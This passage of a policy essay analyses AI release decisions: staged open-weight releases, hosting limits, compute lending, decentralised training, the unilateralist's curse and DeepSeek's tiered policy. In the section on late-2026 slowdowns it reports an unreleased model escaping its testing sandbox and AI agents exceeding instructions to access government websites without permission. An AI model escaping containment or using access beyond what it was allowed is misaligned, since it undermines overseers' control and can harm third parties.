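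A better measure of Glasswing's success than the number of flaws found would therefore be the share of vulnerable machines that had been patched when a comparable model became available for download. Organisations outside the group depended on others to write those patches and had no early access to the model.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the model's potential for both defence and attack. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, opened an API and, after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations, published the weights, so a strong hacking model still became publicly available. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present this as an example of good practice. They don't report how long each stage lasted, what the partners found or what Z.ai changed as a result, so their account shows that staging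 is feasible for an open-weight company but not that it reduced harm.

Commercial needs affected the timing of Moonshot's Kimi releases. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity when it launched Kimi K3 in July, and a company in that position loses little by letting other hosts serve its model. It began hosting the later Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on 4 November. AISI's comparison of that model with Claude Mythos 5 came out 34 days after the weights. A few weeks of hosting can bring in revenue and expose ordinary faults, but in this case that was too little time for the independent comparison to be published before the weights.

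### Hosting as a decision of its own

A developer that decides against publishing a model's weights still has to decide whether and how to host the model. DeepSeek, for example, assesses its weights and its hosted service separately. A hosted model can also be unready for reasons unrelated to criminal misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

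Usage limits slow down attacks that depend on many attempts. OpenAI estimated that a retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking exercise to solve 75% of them. On a hosted service that allowed ten such attempts a day, one account would need 37 days to make that many attempts at a single exercise. An attacker with 37 accounts would need one day, so the limit works only if the host also makes accounts hard to obtain. The host can give verified security teams higher limits.

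Raising prices is a less precise way to prevent misuse, because it can deter legitimate users more than criminals. Each successful attack on a simulated network with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If a host charged ten times as much, a criminal expecting a $50,000 ransom would still pay $420, but a volunteer who wanted to check 100 free software packages might give up. A developer concerned about safety should therefore rely on limits tied to verified users, and set prices with legitimate users in mind.

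The usefulness of monitoring depends heavily on its false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 10 million users are trying to misuse it. An automatic classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 will flag 900 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the host banned everyone flagged, more than nine in ten of the bans would be mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 10,000, about half the bans would be mistakes. That is still too many for automatic bans, but staff could review the roughly 1,900 flagged users. The quality of the classifier can therefore determine how widely a developer can safely open the service.

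The main advantage of hosting a model is being able to withdraw it, but this becomes harder as customers come to depend on the model, which may take them months to replace. A host that may need to withdraw a model suddenly should tell customers so in advance and keep an older, safer version running as a fallback. It should also decide before launch what would trigger withdrawal, because after launch every day offline will lose revenue and anger customers.

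### Slowing down for jobs or public opinion

Experts also worry about AI's effects on jobs and opinion, but developers' rules cover these effects unevenly. DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt cover much the same risks, including large-scale persuasion. Neither covers unemployment or inequality, and Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling didn't either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but the conditions Anthropic has since announced for resuming its delayed work concern safety and security.

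Tse and colleagues have a reasonable case for leaving out "systemic" risks, since they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than hosting does. An employer can replace staff with a hosted model as easily as with a downloaded one, so concern about jobs gives little reason to choose one over the other, though it might be a reason to delay both. Safeguards against misuse wouldn't help, because the employer is using the model as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly argues that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but leave the economic and social effects.

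A delay protects jobs, though, only until a competitor offers a comparable product. Suppose a company has a customer-support agent that would lead employers to cut 12,000 jobs, and a rival will offer an equally good one in four months. If the company withholds its agent for a year, it postpones the cuts by only four months. The workers earn four more months' wages, while employers and their customers go without the savings for that time. If each worker then takes six months to find another job, they still spend a total of 72,000 months unemployed.

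Now suppose the company instead announces the launch three months ahead. Workers who hear about it start looking for work early, so the average time out of work falls to four months and the total to 48,000 months. Employers wait only three months for the agent. The notice helps more than the delay because workers act on it. The four-month figure is an assumption, and notice could also backfire if employers froze recruitment at once in response, which would hurt young applicants most.

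A gradual rollout can also settle disputed facts. Studies in the United States and Denmark could not establish whether AI had caused the fall in hiring of young workers, partly because firms choose for themselves whether to adopt it. A host could remove that problem by choosing at random which firms get access first. If 2,000 firms applied for an agent, it could admit 1,000 immediately, admit the others six months later and compare hiring in the two groups. Six months may be too short to see the full effect, and firms that apply early may be unusual. Still, the host would learn more from this experiment than from withholding the agent from everyone for six months.

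Uncertainty about how chatbots affect public opinion is also a reason to limit a model's use rather than delay its release. In the experiments described earlier, the AI lost its advantage over champion debaters when researchers held it to human typing speed and message length. A host could impose similar limits on political arguments, prohibit campaigns from using the service at scale, and let auditors check whether the chatbot favours one side. However, the software would have to recognise political conversations, and the limits would make some useful answers slower and shorter. The covert chatbot in the same research moved opinion by only about one point in eight weeks, which is a weak reason to withhold the model from everyone. An effect of that size would still justify monitoring a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

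| Measure | What it does about jobs or opinion | What users lose | Does it still work once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Delays the effect until a rival offers a substitute | All use of the model in the meantime | No |
| Advance notice | Gives workers and institutions time to prepare | A few weeks or months of use | Yes, if the notice comes first |
| Usage reporting | Shows which tasks and occupations are changing | Some privacy, unless the host reports only totals | Only for hosts that agree to report |
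| Gradual rollout | Makes it possible to compare early and late users | Some of them wait longer | No |
| Limits on political use | Reduces persuasion on the hosted service | Some legitimate political uses | No |

Withholding a model is easier to justify if the developer is far ahead of its rivals, the disruption would be sudden, and someone has committed to prepare for it during the delay. For example, a government might need nine months to extend unemployment insurance to the workers at risk. A board that cannot name anyone who will act during the delay is only postponing the effect. It is also making labour policy for people who did not choose the board, and if the developer keeps using the model internally, it gains an advantage over every company denied access.

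### The slowdowns of late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the second half of 2026 for safety and security reasons. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing. In late September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the following week.

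On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's own steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed pretraining a model for six weeks, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the dates as November to January. Anthropic separately paused public releases, which Eadicicco (2026) also reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Some news reports confused the two measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, but the model did not yet exist.

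| Company | What it held back | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Confidence that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting the company's safety standard |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security by January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
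| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | A trial waiting period of 14 days after training |

Only the last of these conditions is a fixed period that an outsider could check. The company itself judges whether it has met the others. The waiting period is also much shorter than the one Amodei wants legislators to consider. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help to build the next one.

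The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. To use that time, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says the decision to delay did not follow a security incident.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over Chinese developers. It also allows more progress than it would have a year earlier, because Anthropic was, by METR's estimate, improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

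OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day, but did not announce another pause in it. The statement argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism has some merit, because the proposed limits would "evolve", and a limit that rises with the technology may never stop anything. The thresholds could still constrain a company if someone outside it set the standard of proof.

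Other critics argue that caution also serves a company's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that binds everyone can preserve the leader's position, whatever the leader's motives. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, eleven days after its stock market debut. The rise suggests that the announcement did the company little immediate harm, but it doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

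Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He defends a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but thinks its safety standards are still woefully inadequate, so getting rivals to match them doesn't justify a faster race. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies acknowledge slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

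A delay can be both profitable and right, so the company's motive matters less than whether it would still delay if it lost money by doing so. Anthropic's January decision will be an early test of this, particularly if a rival releases a stronger model before then.

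## Deciding whether to contribute compute

A developer that keeps its own model closed, or postpones training the next one, can still help outsiders by giving or lending them processors. This decision needs its own assessment because the recipient may build and release something the developer would have held back.

### Credits, public pools, joint training and leases

Credits let outside researchers use a company's machines up to a set value. Thinking Machines has announced "Tinker safety grants" for work that strengthens society's defences, without giving an amount or terms. In January 2024, The Verge reported that Microsoft had donated $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud service to a public pool.

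The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pool of computing power, data and models that US agencies and private companies offer to researchers. It began as a pilot, and GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). The centre coordinates outside providers, so the pool still depends on them for machines. NSF also wants start-ups and small businesses to take part, so a company that donates to help university scientists should ask whether it can reserve its gift for them.

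A developer can also contribute compute to a model that several organisations build together. In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral AI, Cursor and Thinking Machines. Nvidia supplies the compute, Nvidia and Mistral build the base model, and the other members contribute data, tests and expertise. Nvidia has promised to publish the result but has not announced how many chips it will use. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) describes a model with one trillion parameters, which gives an idea of the scale. On 1 December, Nvidia said the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, would come out in early 2027.

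Commercial leases are far larger. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to provide Anthropic with its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at this site and a second one, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The companies later changed the terms so that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and neither side can give notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

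### What the chips will train, and who will keep it

Before contributing, a developer should find out what the recipient will train. Experiments on an existing model may not produce anything new that people could misuse, but training a large model from scratch does, and a fairly modest loan can be enough for that. If a developer lends 1,000 chips for a year and each sustains 400 trillion calculations a second, together they perform about 1.3 × 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a run of 2 × 10^25 on the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3. The loan could supply more than half the computing needed to train a leading model of 2023 or 2024.

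The developer also needs to know who will hold the weights. If the recipient will publish them, the developer should ask for the same tests it would run before publishing its own model. If one company will keep them, lending compute strengthens that company, as SpaceX's lease strengthens a competitor of xAI. Credits for hosted fine-tuning avoid much of this problem because the provider keeps the weights.

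### How much the loan adds

A thousand chips running for a year provide 1,000 × 8,760 = 8.76 million chip-hours. The recipients might have obtained some of these anyway, from another donor or their own budgets. The contribution's additionality is the share they would not have obtained otherwise. If they would have found 60% elsewhere, the contribution adds the other 40%, or about 3.5 million chip-hours.

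The developer still gives up all 8.76 million chip-hours. If it could have rented them out at $2 each, it forgoes $17.5 million in rent, or $5 for each chip-hour it adds. Actual rents vary widely. Cruz's *Orion-100B* lists mid-2026 prices of $1.25 an hour for an older A100 chip and about $50 an hour for a machine with eight B200s, or about $6.25 per chip.

A developer can estimate the share of its contributed compute that recipients would have found elsewhere by following up with the applicants it turns down. If it rejects 20 comparable projects and 12 of them find equivalent compute within the year, 60% is a reasonable estimate.

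For a lease, additionality also depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. Anthropic was short of compute because it had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an 80-fold rate. The lease therefore probably put some underused chips to work, though another tenant might have rented them. Whether the lease was good depends on what Anthropic does with the chips.

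### Withdrawal and freed chips

A lender can't take back a finished model, so the timing of withdrawal matters. If the developer delivers its 8.76 million chip-hours in quarterly instalments and stops halfway through the year, it keeps 4.38 million. A long notice period weakens this control. At Colossus 1, a tenant could use about 475 million chip-hours during 90 days' notice, which is 54 times the loan in the example. But a researcher given no notice could lose months of work.

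It is harder to tell whether a contribution helps safety more than general capability. Suppose the recipient of the 1,000 chips is an AI company that promises to use them for safety research. If the company would have spent 60% of those chip-hours on the same research from its own supply, the loan frees about 5.3 million of its own chip-hours for other uses. If it spends them making its models more capable, the loan adds 3.5 million chip-hours to safety research and 5.3 million to capability. The lender can ask the company to keep its own safety computing at last year's level and add the loan on top. This problem doesn't arise with independent researchers who have no chips of their own.

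### How purpose and ownership change the verdict

The table compares five uses of the same loan. In each case, the recipients would have found 60% of the compute elsewhere, and the developer could have spent the $17.5 million on something else. The benefits and harms are invented for illustration. The calculation leaves out what others do with the chips or money the loan frees up.

| What the chips do | Who gets the weights | Benefit per added chip-hour | Expected harm per added chip-hour | Net result after the $17.5 million |
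|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments on existing models | Nobody new | $8 | $0 | +$10.5 million |
| Train a model weaker than existing open ones | Everyone | $7 | $1 | +$3.5 million |
| Train a very strong model | Everyone, without a worst-case test | $9 | $12 | −$28 million |
| Train the same strong model | The group hosts it, and publishes only if it passes the test | $7 | $1 | +$3.5 million |
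| Train the same strong model | One company | $4 | $1 | −$7 million |

The loan breaks even when the benefit exceeds the harm by $5 per added chip-hour. Control over the weights is enough to make the strong model an acceptable use of the computing instead of the worst one. If a single company will keep the model, the developer should charge rent instead of giving the computing away.

How much compute recipients would have found elsewhere matters most for the good projects. If they would have found 80% of it, the loan would add only 1.75 million chip-hours, and even the safety experiments would fall $3.5 million short. The untested strong model would still be a bad use of the compute, because a high share found elsewhere reduces the harm a contribution does but creates no benefit.

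### Training over the internet

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips must exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange compressed results over ordinary internet links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between using these methods for distributed training, where one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, and for decentralised training, where many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator.

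Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, is the best evidence of what strangers can train together. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let anyone with at least eight B200 chips join the training. Each participant trained its own full copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then compressed the changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them. A program checked the uploads and selected up to 20 useful ones per round, and every participant downloaded these and applied their average. This exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

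The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. The method works at this size, though the result is years behind the leading models. The run was also small, with twenty participants using eight chips each, or 160 in total. A loan of 1,000 chips would be about six times as large.

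Cruz objects that hardly anyone can afford to join a run like Covenant-72B. At $50 an hour, one participant's machine costs $438,000 a year. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits a model into parts, so that each participant needs only one chip. Its Orion-100B test in 2026 trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed the chips would reach in one place. Macrocosmos obtained the chips from commercial providers and stopped after two days to save money. By then the model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, so the test demonstrated the system but did not produce a useful model.

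Pluralis has completed a public run on more than 1,700 consumer-grade processors, but the model had only 7.5 billion parameters. Another company, 0G, cites its own 107-billion-parameter demonstration from 2025 but concedes that Covenant-72B is the one that produced a working model people can download.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the largest models. The computing used in internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that small companies and volunteers will assemble enough machines for that this decade. Spreading training across many sites also takes more computing. By a rough extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would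 need six times as much to reach the same quality.

### Sharing in a release without controlling it

A contributor to an open training run helps create weights that nobody can recall once they are released, often without any say over the release. Withdrawing its chips does not remove what they have already added, because each round averages everyone's work. Covenant-72B had about 17 accepted contributors per round, so a typical one supplied roughly 6% of each update. About 24 participants were active at a time, and the organisers kept spares ready to replace any who left. A small contributor would therefore have gained very little by threatening to leave. A developer offering 1,000 chips could bargain for much more if it did so before the run began.

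Letting anyone join a run also makes it very hard to delay publication of the weights. Every Covenant-72B participant had the full model, so any of them could have posted a copy before the organisers did. A developer that wants a safety test before release should choose a run with vetted participants. It might also choose one that splits the model, as Orion-100B did, although whoever assembles the parts still gets all the weights.

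| Condition to agree before training | Why it is hard to add later |
|---|---|
| Filter hazardous material out of the training data | The group would have to repeat the pretraining |
| Limit who may hold full copies, including unfinished versions | Nobody can recall copies that have spread |
| Publish only after a named outside tester reports an agreed result | A bad result cannot reverse publication |
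| Deliver the computing in instalments, each after a check | A lender that has delivered everything has nothing left to withhold |
| Cap the total computing from all lenders | Other lenders could replace chips that one withdraws |

The conditions also need to be specific. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". According to Fortune (2026), this condition was not in the press release, and it is unclear whether it is in the contract. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. A usable condition would specify the triggering event, such as a failed outside test, who judges whether it has occurred, and how soon the computing stops.

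### Spreading power and weakening oversight

Supporters of shared compute argue that it lets more people build AI instead of depending on a few companies. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Contributors could also train on private data, such as records from cars, without handing it to a central company.

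However, borrowed computing spreads power less than computing the recipient owns. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". A university that relies on donated credits similarly loses access when they run out. Public machines can reduce this dependence on companies, and they can support large projects. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared European machines. The largest companies can also use low-communication methods to link their own data centres, so research on these methods may help those already ahead.

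The case against shared compute is that it makes training harder to supervise. A government can fairly easily find a training run that fills a large data centre, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could split a run among several cloud providers to avoid rules that apply above a certain amount of computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, participants exchanged results only every 38 minutes, which leaves little network traffic for a monitor to recognise the run by. If training had no central coordinator, a government would also have nobody it could order to stop the run.

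*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. It also cites Mueller, a sceptic who thinks governing AI compute in general would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. Existing runs are easier to interrupt than these concerns suggest. Covenant-72B depended on a checking program and on storage from the internet company Cloudflare, and losing either would probably have halted it.

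For now, a developer that lends chips to a training run conducted over the internet probably does little to spread power or weaken oversight, because such runs remain far behind those that produce the leading models. Both effects would grow if the runs became larger. A lender can preserve some oversight by requiring the organisers to disclose the total computing power they use from all sources. Without this disclosure, if five companies each lent 1,000 chips, each would see only a fifth of the run.

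## Approving the decision and reviewing it afterwards

A developer can follow every step so far and still misjudge a release, because its tests miss things and its estimates of harm and benefit are partly guesswork. Other companies may not prevent the mistake, because when several could publish a similar model, the one that most overestimates the value of publishing is the most likely to do it, and the release affects everyone.

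### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and built a simple model of it. In the model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want the common good, and each acts if the action seems to do more good than harm. Each person's estimate of the action's value includes a random error, which is as likely to make the estimate too high as too low.

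Suppose that publishing a model is truly worth −1, so nobody should do it, and that developers' estimates of its value have a standard error of 1. A developer wrongly approves if its estimate is too high by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five developers decide independently, all five hold back only 42% of the time (0.84^5), so at least one publishes 58% of the time. With ten developers, the figure is 82%. The most optimistic estimate determines whether the model is published, even though the average of the estimates would be about right.

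One of the paper's historical examples resembles publishing weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than the bomb's spread would. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were right, but no government that disagreed could reverse the decision.

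The unilateralist's curse is milder for actions that people can undo, so it matters less for hosting a model than for publishing its weights. It is also milder when developers make similar errors. If five developers all trust the same flawed test, they will make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one of them publishes is no higher than it would be with a single developer. The theory assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but commercial interest can make the problem worse, because a company that profits from publishing will tend to overestimate the value of doing so.

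### Correcting for the curse

The most direct remedy is to share evidence before anyone acts. If the five developers averaged their estimates, they would wrongly publish only about 1% of the time. But companies guard their test results from rivals, and some results would be dangerous to circulate. People can also disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. Experienced bidders make a similar correction at auctions, where the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. In one of the paper's examples, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can act, they should do so when their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four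 can, above 1.

Under the same assumptions, learning that others have held back can reverse a developer's decision to release. A developer whose estimate is +1 should expect a true value of only about +0.5, because a high estimate is partly luck. If it then learns that four other developers independently judged the release harmful, it should expect a value of about −0.5 and hold back. This applies only if the others held back because of the danger. Anthropic, for example, earns its money from hosting Claude, so its decision to keep the weights closed is weak evidence that publishing them would do harm.

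Developers could also let somebody else decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, considers several ways to do this. People can defer to an existing law or institution, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or act only if they think such a vote would favour acting. The table compares some decision rules for five developers whose errors are independent, where a harmful release is worth −1 and a beneficial one +1.

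| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that nobody makes a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| One developer chosen beforehand | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any of the five can block | 0.01% | 58% |

Giving everyone a veto creates what Bostrom and colleagues call the same problem "with merely the sign reversed", because the most pessimistic estimate then determines what happens. They mention the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example. A company can create this problem internally by requiring separate approval from its safety, legal, security, policy and communications teams. If each team judges the whole release independently, the company will often block good releases. It can avoid this by giving each team a narrower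 question, such as whether the release is legal, and leaving the overall judgement to one body.

A vote among developers would be hard to arrange. Rivals who voted on each other's products might be accused of collusion, and a developer that refused to take part could still publish its model. Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should vote. Counting only those able to act leaves out the people who would be harmed and anyone who never built a model because they thought it was a bad idea. National laws solve the problem only within a country, so if companies in several countries can publish, the most permissive country decides for all of them.

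A single developer can still get some of the benefit of a vote by asking several outside experts for their estimates. It should collect the estimates before the experts talk to each other or learn what the company wants, because averaging improves accuracy only if the experts' errors differ.

### Is acting alone usually good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that acting without permission has mostly turned out well in the past. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals. It adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further.

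Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2013, including that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggested that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggested that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right level of independence, in which case removing it would have made things worse.

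How much a developer should correct for the unilateralist's curse therefore depends on the other pressures it faces. A company that makes its money from hosting already has a strong reason to keep weights closed, and may well be too cautious about releasing a weak model. A company whose business depends on publishing weights is biased towards release, so it has more reason to correct for the curse. A reader's comment on the post suggests a sensible compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Reviewers can form their own views and defend unpopular ones, while the company bases its decision on all the reviewers' views.

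### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's new policy shows how a company that favours open weights can organise such a decision. In an earlier description of its technology, DeepSeek said that it released all its model weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. The 12-page policy summary it published on 3 December 2026 keeps its general commitment to open weights but makes each release conditional. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek approves hosting and weights separately, so it may clear a model for its website but not for download.

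DeepSeek tests each model in the four risk areas its policy covers, from cyberattacks to loss of control. According to 赵's (2026) *Beijing News* article, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the tests assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek repeats the tests without the hosted service's guardrails.

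DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three tiers in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. For example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on hacking and the best hosted model scores 80. A candidate that scores 50 is in L1, the lowest tier, one that scores 65 is in L2, and one that scores 85 is in L3. A model in L3 for hacking faces the strictest conditions for its weights, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

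| Tier in a risk area | Comparison | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading hosted models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin |

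The fullest press account, 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that safeguards for an L2 model should preferably be ones that still work after publication. That favours filtering the training data over adding a filter to the website. For each danger, DeepSeek records five things:

- how severe the harm would be
- how likely it is
- how uncertain the estimate is, and why
- how much the model adds to existing risk
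- how much it adds to the risk that builds up over successive releases

Recording cumulative risk is better than considering only marginal risk, but it will help only if DeepSeek measures it from a fixed date and is willing to refuse a release because the total is too high.

The DeepSeek committee that approves L2 and L3 weights has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the teams that evaluate models from the teams that release them.

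This separation protects the test results, but the committee that interprets them still includes people with an interest in the release. If it had one member from each of the seven groups and decided by simple majority, the members from management, model, product and operations could outvote safety, legal and policy. If the safety member had a veto, one person's pessimism could stop any release. The members' estimates also wouldn't be independent, because they would all have read the same report. DeepSeek could improve the committee's judgement by always including outsiders and asking each member to write down an estimate before the discussion.

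### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some parts of this policy much more easily than others.

| Commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Assign tiers by comparison with other models | Roughly, if DeepSeek publishes its scores and names the models it compared |
| Test without guardrails | Yes, by repeating the tests once the weights are public |
| Explain each release in the model card, the document published with a model | Yes |
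| Consider a staged release | No, because DeepSeek can consider it and decide against it |
| Keep evaluators separate from release teams | Only with access to the company |
| Leave a safety margin for L3 models | No, unless DeepSeek shares its internal record |

DeepSeek promises that each model card will name the risks assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. Anyone can check whether it does. Publishing the weights also lets other people repeat DeepSeek's tests in ways that a closed model doesn't allow, although by then it is too late to stop the release.

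The least evidence is available for the most dangerous models. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. An outsider could therefore confirm that a model was in L3 but not that publishing it was safe. METR had a similar problem with gpt-oss, when OpenAI did not show it the thresholds for biological risk. DeepSeek could let an outside reviewer read the full record and publish only a conclusion, which would keep dangerous details private.

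The policy also relies partly on licence terms. According to 程, the licence and acceptable-use terms cover all the dangers that the policy identifies. The MIT License doesn't prohibit misuse, so any ban has to come from separate terms, which a criminal with a private copy can ignore.

刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's next few L1 releases won't resolve that doubt, because the company would have published those models under its old approach too. A better test will come when it has an L3 model that customers want and a rival is about to release a similar one. If DeepSeek then withholds the weights, or publishes them with enough evidence to convince a sceptical reviewer, outsiders will have reason to trust the policy.

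### How other companies' policies compare

The main American developers have taken different positions on open weights. All four companies in the table had 2025 policies that allowed them to consider what rivals were doing.

| Company | Approach to weights in 2025 | What its 2025 policy allowed when rivals took risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hosted its strongest models and published gpt-oss after retraining it for harm | Lower safeguards, after confirming the facts, announcing the change and judging that overall risk would not rise meaningfully |
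| Anthropic | Published no Claude weights | Lower safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | Hosted Gemini and published the smaller Gemma models | Make its own adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | Published Llama weights, but planned not to release a model that it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the risk | Treat a model as "critical" only if that particular model was necessary for a catastrophe |

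OpenAI's clause has more conditions than the others. It would also leave more evidence, because the company would have to announce the change. Anthropic's clause would at least put the overall danger on record. Anthropic's policy is the hardest to reconcile with open weights, because from May 2025 the company protected its strongest models' weights against theft, and a company that considers such theft dangerous would struggle to justify releasing the weights to everyone.

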